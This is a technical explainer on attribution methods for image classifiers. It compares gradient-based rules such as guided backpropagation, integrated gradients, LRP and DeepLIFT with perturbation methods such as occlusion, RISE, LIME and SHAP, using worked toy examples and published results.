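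### Three rules for going back through a ReLU

In the backward pass, each ReLU receives a signal from the layers above and either passes it on or replaces it with zero. Three methods share every other step and differ only in this rule. Here they are for four units:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation in the forward pass | 1 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| Signal arriving from above | 2 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
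| Gradient passes on | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Deconvolutional network passes on | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient passed back through a ReLU is zero wherever the pre-activation was negative. Units B and D were off, and a tiny change would leave them off, so they have no local effect on the score. Unit C was on and its activation lowers the score, so its gradient of −1 passes back unchanged.

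In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) designed the deconvolutional network to show the input pattern that had activated a chosen unit. It runs the network's operations in reverse. At a pooling step it puts each value back where the maximum had been, at a ReLU it removes negative values, and at a convolution it applies the flipped filter. They removed negative values because activations after ReLU are never negative, so their reconstruction shouldn't be either. Simonyan and colleagues then showed that all these steps except the one at the ReLU are the same as in ordinary backpropagation. At a ReLU, the deconvolutional network keeps positive values and removes negative ones whether or not the unit was on, so it passes on the 3 at unit B, which contributed nothing to this picture's score, and drops the −1 at unit C, which did contribute.

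Guided backpropagation applies both conditions, so a signal passes back through a ReLU only if it is positive and the unit was on. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* because the deconvolutional network gave poor images for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling, and the new images were much sharper. They point out that neither method computes a true gradient. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tries two versions of guided backpropagation, one that modifies every ReLU and one that modifies only those in the convolutional layers.

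Dropping negative signals hides evidence against a class, and it can also hide evidence for it. One example is a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), at x = 0.5. Raising x raises the output at a rate of 1, because it lowers the ReLU value that is subtracted from 1. The backward signal arriving at the ReLU is −1. The gradient passes it on, and the negative weight on x turns it into +1. The deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation both discard the signal at the ReLU, so they give x an importance of zero.

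The sharp maps that guided backpropagation produces are therefore weak evidence that it explains the network's decision. In Smilkov and colleagues' comparison, its maps were the sharpest, but it often failed on uniform backgrounds and was the worst at separating two objects of different classes in one image. Kim and colleagues cite a proof that guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network partly recover the input image, independently of the decision.

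Kim and colleagues' own rule, RectGrad, multiplies each unit's activation by its incoming signal and passes the signal on only if the product exceeds a threshold. In the table the products are 2, 0, −3 and 0, so with a threshold of zero only the signal at unit A passes, as in guided backpropagation. They used a much stricter threshold, the 98th percentile of the products in each layer. On a picture of a cabbage butterfly, thresholds above the 95th percentile left mainly the spots on the wing. But a rule that keeps only the top 2% of signals will produce a clean map even if it keeps the wrong ones.

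### Saturation

The same one-input network shows a problem with using the gradient itself as an attribution. Its output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the pre-activation is −1, so the ReLU is off and the gradient is 0. A zero gradient correctly reflects that a tiny change at x = 2 has no effect on the output. But moving x from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and the gradient gives x, the only input, no credit for that rise.

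SmoothGrad helps here only if the noise is large enough to move some samples back past x = 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the averaged gradient is still practically 0, and with a standard deviation of 1 it is about 0.16.

Ablation can fail in the same way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a two-input version that can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with both inputs at 1. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough by itself. Removing one input at a time therefore gives each an importance of zero, although removing both drops the output to 0.

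Saturation also happens in full-sized networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots Inception V4's output for the correct class as a photograph fades in from a baseline. The output climbs early and then flattens, so small changes to the full photograph barely affect the output.

### Integrated gradients

If the gradient at the picture misses the rise, one can collect gradients along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues take the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, average each feature's derivative along it, and multiply by how far the feature moved:

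```
IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα
```

In the saturated example, the input at fraction α of the path is 2α. The derivative is 1 while 2α is below 1 and 0 afterwards, so its average over the path is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the path's length of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the output. In the two-input version, each input gets an attribution of 0.5.

The scores always add up in this way, and the proof of completeness is short. Define g(α) as the output at fraction α of the path, and apply the chain rule:

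```
g(α)  = F( x′ + α(x − x′) )
g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i

F(x) − F(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σ_i IG_i(x)
```

The proof needs F to be continuous, and differentiable at almost every point of the path. ReLU networks normally meet both conditions.

In practice, a sum over m steps replaces the integral. For the saturated example, ten equally spaced steps ending at the input give 0.8 and a hundred give 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though a translation model took up to 1,000. Completeness requires the scores to sum to F(x) − F(x′), so they advise comparing the two values and adding steps if they differ by too much.

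Integrated gradients keeps the sign of each contribution. For example, on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, the scores were concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions. They were positive around the edge of a lesion and negative inside it, which suggests that the network relied on the boundary. A map of only the positive evidence would have shown a ring, but not that the inside of the lesion counted against the grade.

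### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method by properties that they think any attribution should have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Dummy: a feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they are built.
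- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- Completeness, as proved above.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity, as the saturated example shows. Path methods, which accumulate gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy the first five properties. Sundararajan and colleagues use a theorem from the economics of cost sharing to argue that only path methods satisfy dummy, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness together. The straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry.

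But integrated gradients is no longer unique if we allow averaging over several paths. Shapley values average over every order of adding the features, and each order is a path from the baseline to the input. They satisfy the same properties but can give different attributions. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) outputs 1 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes the entire output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. Shapley values attribute half to each input, because the output stays at zero until both have been added.

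Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers in such cases somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to give all the attribution to one input, because both are relevant. Each answer seems reasonable for a different purpose. Someone who wants to raise the output needs to know that x₁ is the bottleneck, while someone asking what the output requires needs to know about both inputs.

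Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) caution in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that such axioms, even together, may not be enough for a useful explanation.

### Which baseline?

The axioms don't determine the baseline x′, and the attributions depend on it. In Sarpong and Commey's example, a product of two inputs, changing the baseline shifted all the attribution to one input. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline with a near-zero score and no signal. A near-zero score alone isn't enough, because one could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until it scored zero for "elephant", and using it as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope in the attributions. They accept either a black image or random noise, but note that black may give cleaner edges.

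The usual criticism of integrated gradients is that any pixel matching the baseline gets zero attribution, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero. With a black baseline, for example, the black pixels of a cat get no attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that a baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. The article also gives a starker example from medical records, in which a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal but gets zero importance against a baseline of zeros.

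The article compares several replacements:

| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| One colour, such as black | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| Maximum distance: every pixel as far as possible from its own value | Carries a lot of information about the picture, so it hardly stands for absence |
| A blurred copy of the picture | Favours fine detail; pixels similar to their neighbours score low |
| Random noise | Pixels that match the noise by chance score low |

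Averaging over many random baselines removes the chance matches. Expected gradients does this efficiently by drawing a new baseline and a new point on the path for each gradient. The scores then add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. If the baselines are noisy copies of the picture, the method is close to SmoothGrad, except that expected gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the picture and the noisy copy.

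Expected gradients replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that a black baseline gives too little attribution to dark pixels and that expected gradients gives too much to the background, so it samples baselines from around the input instead. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) proposes a baseline designed to be uninformative and uses the same baseline in its ablation test for evaluation. A good result on that test is harder to interpret because the method and the test share an assumption about how to represent missing features.

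Much of the disagreement is about whether the baseline is part of the user's question or a nuisance. If a user asks why the network's output differs from its output on a black image, a black pixel should score zero. A user who asks whether the network relied on a cat's black fur wants a different comparison, perhaps with a cat of another colour. No baseline can represent the absence of input, because a convolutional network always receives some value at every pixel. It therefore makes sense to report the baseline with the attribution map and to try more than one.

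### Gradient times input, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Integrated gradients takes many passes through the network. Three other methods estimate contributions in a single backward pass.

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by its derivative. The product is a first-order estimate of how far the score would fall if the pixel were set to zero, and it is exact in a linear model. People first used it because it made maps sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge between black and white in the image can appear in the product even if the gradient has no edge there. A better reason to multiply, given by Ancona and colleagues, is that it turns a local attribution into an estimate of a global one.

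The implied baseline is an input of zero, which isn't always a black image. Many networks, including the one Simonyan and colleagues used, were trained on images with the average subtracted, so for them an input of zero is the average training image.

Gradient times input doesn't solve saturation, because a zero gradient times any input is still zero. Its attributions also jump at thresholds. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). Gradient times input assigns x a contribution of 0 at x = 9.9. At x = 10.1, it assigns 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias, although the output is only 0.1.

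Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts from the class score and distributes it backwards. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its pre-activation z_j:

```
R_i = Σ_j ( w_ji · x_i / z_j ) · R_j
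```

The version called ε-LRP adds a small number ε to the denominator so that it never gets too close to zero.

With ReLU, this turns out to be gradient times input again. To see why, write each unit's relevance as its activation times some factor, R_j = ReLU(z_j) · c_j. Substituting this into the rule gives

```
R_i = x_i · Σ_j w_ji · ( ReLU(z_j) / z_j ) · c_j
```

The ratio in brackets is 1 if the unit was on and 0 if it was off, which is the derivative of ReLU. So the factors c follow ordinary backpropagation, and at the pixels they equal the gradient. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) restates the result using a Taylor expansion, in which both methods assign a pixel its own first-order term and nothing from its interactions with other pixels.

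DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, runs an explicit baseline through the network, records every unit's value, and explains differences from those values. At each ReLU, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the change in output divided by the change in input. In the saturated example, going from x = 0 to x = 2 moves the pre-activation from 1 to −1 and the activation from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5. The two minus signs cancel, and the contribution of x is 0.5 × 2 = 1, as with integrated gradients. For the threshold unit at x = 10.1, DeepLIFT gives x a contribution of 0.1.

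Written this way, the methods differ only in a factor at each ReLU and a final multiplication. Here z⁰ is the unit's pre-activation at the baseline:

| Method | Factor at each ReLU | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 if z > 0, otherwise 0 | x |
| ε-LRP | ReLU(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | x − x′ |

Ancona and colleagues proved when these methods give the same attributions. ε-LRP equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. If the network also has no biases, ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero, because an input of zero then makes every z⁰ zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives the same result in such a network. Without biases, multiplying every pixel by a positive factor multiplies every pre-activation by the same factor, so no unit switches on or off between the baseline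 and the image. The gradient is therefore constant along the path, and its average equals the gradient at the image.

The four methods therefore give the same answer in a ReLU network without biases, so their agreement does not independently confirm it. VGG-16 has biases, so the methods can give different answers there. Both toy examples in which gradient times input failed depended on a bias: the 1 in 1 − x and the −10 in x − 10.

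DeepLIFT is often a good approximation to integrated gradients, according to Ancona and colleagues' experiments, especially on simple models. It lacks implementation invariance, however. These two networks have the same output for every input:

```
f = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )
g = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )
```

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks return 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, whereas DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Sundararajan and colleagues use this pair to criticise both DeepLIFT and LRP, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the criticism. Whether it holds for LRP depends on the version. If the denominator leaves out the biases, LRP gives the same attributions as DeepLIFT. But ε-LRP with the biases included equals gradient times input, which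 is (3, −1) for both networks.

Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. They introduced it for functions like min(x₁, x₂), where Rescale assigns the entire contribution to the smaller input. RevealCancel's attributions are closer to Shapley values than Rescale's.

### Splitting the network in two

All these methods have to deal with the fact that an inactive ReLU outputs zero whatever its pre-activation was. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, avoid this by rewriting the network. For any two numbers a and b,

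```
ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b
```

They split each layer's weights into positive and negative parts and carry two streams through the network, one for each term on the right. The difference between the streams always equals the original activation, so the predictions don't change and the network doesn't need retraining. The streams use only nonnegative weights, so each one is monotone (raising an input never lowers the output) and convex.

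On the flipped patch, the edge filter's pre-activation was −13 because the bright side and the bias added 3 and the dark-to-bright contrast subtracted 16. After ReLU, the activation is 0. In the split network, the two streams hold max(3, 16) = 16 and 16. Their difference is still 0, but their values preserve the strong negative evidence.

Because nothing cancels, the numbers in both streams grow very large in a deep network. Zimmermann and Loho therefore shift the activations in the forward pass and subtract α times a correction term from the gradients in the backward pass. At α = 0.5 the result is a multiple of the original gradient, and at α = 0 it is the raw gradient of the split network. Their best settings are 0.3 to 0.4, so, as with guided backpropagation, the signal that reaches the heatmap is not the gradient of the original network.

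They combined this signal with LayerCAM's formula, without its final ReLU, to get SplitCAM. They also built versions of the plain gradient and LRP. They chose layers and settings on 50 ImageNet pictures and tested on 566 others. The pointing game measures how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Pixel flipping replaces the top 20% of pixels, most important first, and measures how fast the class score falls. Maximum sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the picture changes slightly. These are some of the results for VGG-16.

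| Method | Pointing game (high is good) | Pixel flipping (high) | Maximum sensitivity (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, later layer | 0.938 | 1.590 | 0.456 |
| SplitCAM, earlier layer | 0.836 | 2.404 | 1.012 |
| LayerCAM, same earlier layer | 0.798 | 2.474 | 2.656 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.887 | 2.091 | 0.375 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.797 | 1.851 | 1.069 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.726 | 1.945 | 1.053 |
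| Random scores | 0.458 | 1.585 | not given |

SplitCAM scores 0.938 in the pointing game, a clear gain of about 29 pictures out of 566 over guided backpropagation, the best older method. But the same setting does no better than random scores on pixel flipping. The setting that does well on pixel flipping uses an earlier layer, where LayerCAM still scores slightly higher, although LayerCAM's maps are much less stable. On ResNet-18, SplitCAM beat LayerCAM in the pointing game by 0.972 to 0.971, or about one picture.

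The comparison is also somewhat uneven because Zimmermann and Loho searched over layers for their own methods and for LayerCAM, guided backpropagation and LRP, but ran integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with default settings.

Varying α while keeping everything else fixed is a better test of the splitting itself. For SplitCAM at the later layer, lowering α from 0.5 (the ordinary gradient) to 0.4 raised the pointing game score from 0.868 to 0.938, while pixel flipping fell from 1.607 to 1.585. So the extra information in the streams helped the map find the object but did not make its highest-scoring pixels matter more to the class score.

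## Occlusion and random masks: changing the image and watching the score

Gradients and relevance rules estimate how the output would change if part of an image were missing, while perturbation methods measure the change by running the network on altered images. But the user has to decide which parts to remove together and what to replace them with, and both decisions can change the heatmap.

### Sliding a grey patch

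Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion to find out whether a network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. The procedure is short:

1. Run the network on the whole picture and record the probability of the correct class.
2. Cover a square in one corner with grey and run the network again.
3. Store the fall in probability as the importance of that position.
4. Move the square by a fixed step, the stride, and repeat until it has crossed the whole picture.

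In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". In another picture, the most active channel of the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on a car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. So the most active channel doesn't necessarily mark the region that most affects the class score.

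For a picture W pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and a stride of s, occlusion takes ((W − p)/s + 1)² forward passes, plus one for the original. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) used a 29-pixel patch with a stride of 3 on pictures 224 pixels wide, which gives 66 positions in each direction, or 4,356 passes. A 64-pixel patch with a stride of 8 would take 441, and centring a patch on every pixel would take 50,176.

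Patch size affects the heatmap as well as the running time. In *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of one photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and the heatmap focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. They explain that the network is nonlinear, so the result depends on how many pixels are removed together. A small patch over a dog's ear, for example, leaves most of the dog visible. Agarwal and Nguyen compared patches from 5 to 53 pixels wide on 1,000 pictures and also got inconsistent heatmaps. No single size is correct, because each measures the effect of removing a different amount of the image.

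The function max(x₁, x₂), with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, behaves like the saturated two-input network. Either input alone keeps the output at 1, so occlusion gives both an importance of 0. A patch that covered both inputs would lower the output from 1 to 0, but it could cover both only if they were close together. If a photograph had a dog at each end, occluding one dog at a time could make both seem unimportant.

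### RISE: many random masks

One remedy is to cover many parts of the picture at once, in random combinations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do this as follows for a picture 224 pixels wide:

1. Draw a 7-by-7 grid of zeros and ones, each with probability one half.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256, so that each cell becomes a soft-edged block about 32 pixels wide.
3. Cut out a 224-by-224 window at a random offset, which moves the block edges to different places in different masks.
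4. Multiply the picture by this mask, which darkens some regions and keeps others, and record the class probability.
5. After N masks, average the masks, weighting each by its probability.

With f for the class probability, I for the picture and M_i(u) for the value of mask i at pixel u, the importance of the pixel is

```
S(u) = 1 / (N · E[M(u)]) · Σ_i f(I ⊙ M_i) · M_i(u)
```

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[M(u)] is the mask's average value, which is one half here. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They avoided switching pixels on and off independently because tiny scattered changes can have adversarial effects on a network, and because this would allow 2^50,176 possible masks. The coarse grid reduces that number to 2^49, but 4,000 masks are still a very small sample.

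*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, if we ignore the soft edges, S(u) is the average class probability over the masks that kept pixel u. Because S(u) is an average rather than a difference, an irrelevant pixel doesn't get zero. Suppose the max function has a third input, x₃, that it ignores. The output is 1 whenever a mask keeps x₁ or x₂, so each of them gets 1. A mask that keeps x₃ also keeps at least one of the other two with probability 3/4, so x₃ gets 0.75. The order is right, but a reader can't tell from a raw RISE value whether a pixel contributed anything. Subtracting the average output over the masks that removed each input would give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

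RISE can help explain a network's mistakes. When ResNet-50 found a cow in a photograph of sheep, the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. But the maps can be noisy, especially when objects differ in size, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many masks. The settings also vary between papers. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 6,000 masks and keeps each cell with a probability of only 0.1, so the masked images are mostly dark.

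### Searching for the best mask

Instead of drawing masks at random, one can search for the smallest mask that changes the output. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a mask value m(u) between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it, for example with a blurred version. They define two objectives:

```
deletion:      minimize  λ · Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + f(masked picture)
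preservation:  minimize  λ · Σ_u m(u)       − f(masked picture)
```

The deletion mask removes the smallest region whose loss destroys the class probability, and the preservation mask keeps the smallest region that is enough to maintain it. The constant λ sets the penalty on the region's size. For the max function with three inputs and a small λ, the deletion mask removes both x₁ and x₂, while the preservation mask keeps only one of them, and it doesn't matter which. Preservation can therefore leave out a region that would have been sufficient by itself.

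Fong and Vedaldi find the mask by gradient descent, so their method belongs to both the perturbation and gradient families. Without constraints, the search easily finds masks that lower the probability by fooling the network, much as an adversarial image does. One such mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and another left a pole in place and put sharp artifacts in the sky.

Fong and Vedaldi force the mask to be smooth. They optimize a 28-by-28 mask and enlarge it, penalizing differences between neighbouring values. They also shift the picture by a few random pixels at each of 300 steps so that the mask can't depend on exact alignment. On a photograph of a plate with chocolate sauce, the resulting mask covered the spoon. They also tested a case where another method disagreed with theirs. The other method had highlighted a truck's back bumper, but covering the bumper raised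 the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850.

The weights in the objective are a nuisance, however. Probability, area and smoothness have no common unit, so different weights produce different masks and nothing says which is right. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the area instead:

```
m_a = the smooth mask of area a that maximizes the class score
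a*  = the smallest a for which the score reaches a chosen threshold
```

To enforce the mask's target area, the method sorts the mask's values and penalizes their distance from a list with the right number of zeros followed by ones. To make the mask smooth, it spreads each value to neighbouring pixels with a fading kernel and takes the maximum at each pixel, instead of the average used in ordinary blurring. This keeps pixels at 1 unchanged while letting the mask's edges fade gradually.

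Fong and colleagues ran the search on VGG-16 for six areas, from 5% to 80% of the picture, with 1,600 steps each. For a porcupine, keeping only the best 15% of the picture gave a higher class score than the whole picture did. Blurring a region of about 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. They argue that the smallest mask that reaches the threshold is informative about all smaller ones, since none of them reaches it. This is true by definition for the real optimum among smooth masks, but gradient descent may not find it.

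### LIME and Shapley values on segments

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the results of random masking. It first divides the picture into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. It then greys out random sets of segments, records the class probability for each altered picture, and fits a linear function g of which segments were visible:

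```
minimize  Σ_z π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )²
g(z) = φ₀ + Σ_i φ_i · z_i
```

Here z_i is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if not, and φ_i is the segment's importance. The weight π(z) is larger for pictures closer to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues kept only ten segments per explanation so that people could read it. Explaining one prediction of an Inception network took them about ten minutes. They also acknowledged that segments can't explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", for example, no individual segment accounts for the label.

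Suppose LIME explains max(x₁, x₂) and halves a sample's weight for each missing input. The fit then gives each input an attribution of 1/3. Equal weights would give each 1/2, so the attributions depend on a weighting that the user chooses more or less by convention.

Shapley values, with the segments as the players, replace that choice with a plain average over all orders. If x₁ comes first, it raises the maximum from 0 to 1 and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, the roles swap, so averaging the two orders gives each input one half. For n segments the formula is

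```
φ_i = Σ_S  |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ·  [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]
```

where S runs over all sets of segments without i, and f(S) is the output when only the segments in S are visible. Here are the results for the function with an irrelevant third input:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| LIME, weight halved per missing input | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
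| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate that uses only the set in which everything else is visible. They call it unbiased if the covered features are independent of the rest. That condition doesn't seem sufficient. Even if the two inputs of the max function were statistically independent, occlusion would still give 0 where the Shapley value is one half, because the inputs interact inside the function.

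A picture with 50 segments has about 10¹⁵ subsets, so practical methods sample them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave Shapley-based attributions the name SHAP and showed that LIME's own regression returns Shapley values if the weights are right. A mask with k of n segments visible needs the weight

```
π = (n − 1) / ( C(n, k) · k · (n − k) )
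```

where C(n, k) is the number of masks of that size. For 50 segments, all the masks with one visible segment together get a total weight of 1, as do all those with one missing, while the masks that show exactly half get 0.08. LIME, by contrast, favours only the nearly complete pictures. The full and the empty picture get infinite weight, which forces the fit through both and gives the method completeness. This version, Kernel SHAP, returns exact values only if it uses every subset.

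Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy completeness, give zero to features already missing from the input, and never fall when a model changes so that a feature contributes more. But the theorem assumes that f(S) is already defined, so someone must still choose what to feed the network in place of a missing segment. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three common choices: a fixed baseline, values drawn from the feature's overall distribution, or values drawn from its distribution given the visible features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the third. They then simplify it by assuming that features are independent and the model is linear, which leads back to inserting average values. The independence assumption fits images poorly because neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent on each other.

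### A masked picture is a strange picture

The main objection to all these methods, which also applies to deletion tests, is that the class probability may fall because a photograph with grey holes is unlike the training images, rather than because the mask removed evidence for the class.

In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, covering part of a freight car with a grey patch lowered the car's probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out scattered segments of the background, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. They also examined 100,000 LIME samples from 200 pictures. ResNet-50 put about a fifth of them into three classes, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom), which are plausible labels for a picture full of irregular grey pieces.

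Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found the same pattern when they blacked out 16-pixel squares. ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", even when they covered the least important regions first. Once a quarter of the picture was missing, the predictions were mostly unrelated to its content. They also made LIME explanations with eight different fill colours and compared the top segments for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed little more than random ones would.

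Training the network on pictures with half the squares blacked out made it much less sensitive to the holes. But the resulting heatmap explains the retrained network rather than the original, as with CAM on a modified VGG-16. With a transformer that splits a picture into pieces, one can instead leave a piece out of the input, which a convolutional network doesn't allow.

### Grey, blur or invented content

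Removing part of an image leaves a gap that has to be filled with something. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the gap in four ways and used Inception-v3 to classify the species. The network had classified 92.3% of the original photographs correctly. An inpainting model, a second network trained to complete pictures, generated one of the four fillings.

| Filling | Still classified correctly | Main drawback |
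|---|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% | Leaves colours and outline |
| Grey | 13.3% | Leaves the outline and adds sharp edges |
| Generated background | 8.9% | Depends on the second network |
| Random noise | 4.4% | Looks least like a photograph |

Agarwal and Nguyen take the low figure for generated backgrounds as evidence that inpainting removes the bird effectively. But noise scored lower still, and a low figure could reflect confusion rather than lost evidence. Stronger evidence for inpainting comes from patches that miss the object. A grey 53-pixel patch outside the object's bounding box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, and an inpainted patch changed it by 0.04. Some of the 0.04 may be a real effect of context, but much of the difference between the two patches is probably a reaction to the grey. Blur leaves some of the evidence in place. ResNet-50 still gave the correct class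 an average probability of 0.32 when the entire picture was blurred.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, had already filled masked regions with generated content while searching for a mask. They point out that the heatmap then shows which region would change the output if it contained something else that plausibly fits there. On ResNet, the inpainted version put the smallest share of its map outside the object's bounding box. Localization tests like this one are limited because a network may really use the background.

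The two groups disagree about which objective suits an inpainting model. Chang and colleagues prefer preservation, because a deletion mask can succeed by nudging the network towards any of 999 other classes. Agarwal and Nguyen prefer deletion, because preservation makes the inpainting model generate a background from the object alone, and their model added feathers and beaks to the background. Both problems seem real, with the first arising in the search for a mask and the second in the inpainting.

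### Experiments since 2025

*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes inpainted pictures as staying within the distribution of natural ones. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, found that this depends on the inpainting model. They altered 10,000 ImageNet pictures five times each and measured how far the results lay from real pictures in the last pooling layer of InceptionV3, the convolutional network they were explaining. Filling each segment with its own average colour gave a distance of 30.5, closer to real pictures than the 56.5 from DeepFill, the older inpainting model that Agarwal and Nguyen had used. The newer LaMa gave 6.7.

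The filling also changed the attributions. Lindl and colleagues ran LIME on a picture of a band-aid and tried eight fixed-colour fillings, including black and several averages of the surroundings. LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important segment with any of these, but it did with LaMa. A flat colour can fail because it resembles what it replaces, or because the outline of the hole still reveals the object.

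LaMa can fill a hole so well that it restores the object that was removed. In a picture of rose hips, a thin rim of fruit remained outside the segment, and LaMa rebuilt the hips from it, so the class probability stayed high. Widening the hole by eight pixels got rid of the hips.

LaMa improved LIME's results modestly in a test on 100 pictures. Lindl and colleagues cropped each picture to its most important segments and scored the crop by its size and class probability, where lower was better. LIME with LaMa averaged −1.82 at the best of four settings tried on these same pictures, and ordinary LIME averaged −1.63, but the scores for the middle half of the pictures spanned about 1.1 points with either method. An explanation took 12 seconds with LaMa and 4 with ordinary LIME.

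Repeated runs with new random masks agreed best for ordinary LIME, with a rank agreement of 0.89 out of 1, against 0.85 with LaMa inpainting and 0.72 with DeepFill inpainting. Agarwal and Nguyen had found that inpainting made LIME more consistent, but their ordinary LIME filled masked regions with plain grey, and they used half as many samples and a different network. Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting adds variation because the content painted into one region depends on which other regions are masked.

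*Back to the Baseline* (2025) raises a further difficulty with fillings generated by diffusion models, which is that the change in output reflects both the inpainting model and the classifier, and the two effects are hard to separate. Simple fillings aren't neutral either. In the same paper, a ResNet50V2 given several common fillings as complete images predicted a class with high confidence for some of them. Other kinds of image may have no obvious value for "absent". *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which covers satellite images, notes that zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image and that near-infrared bands always contain some radiation.

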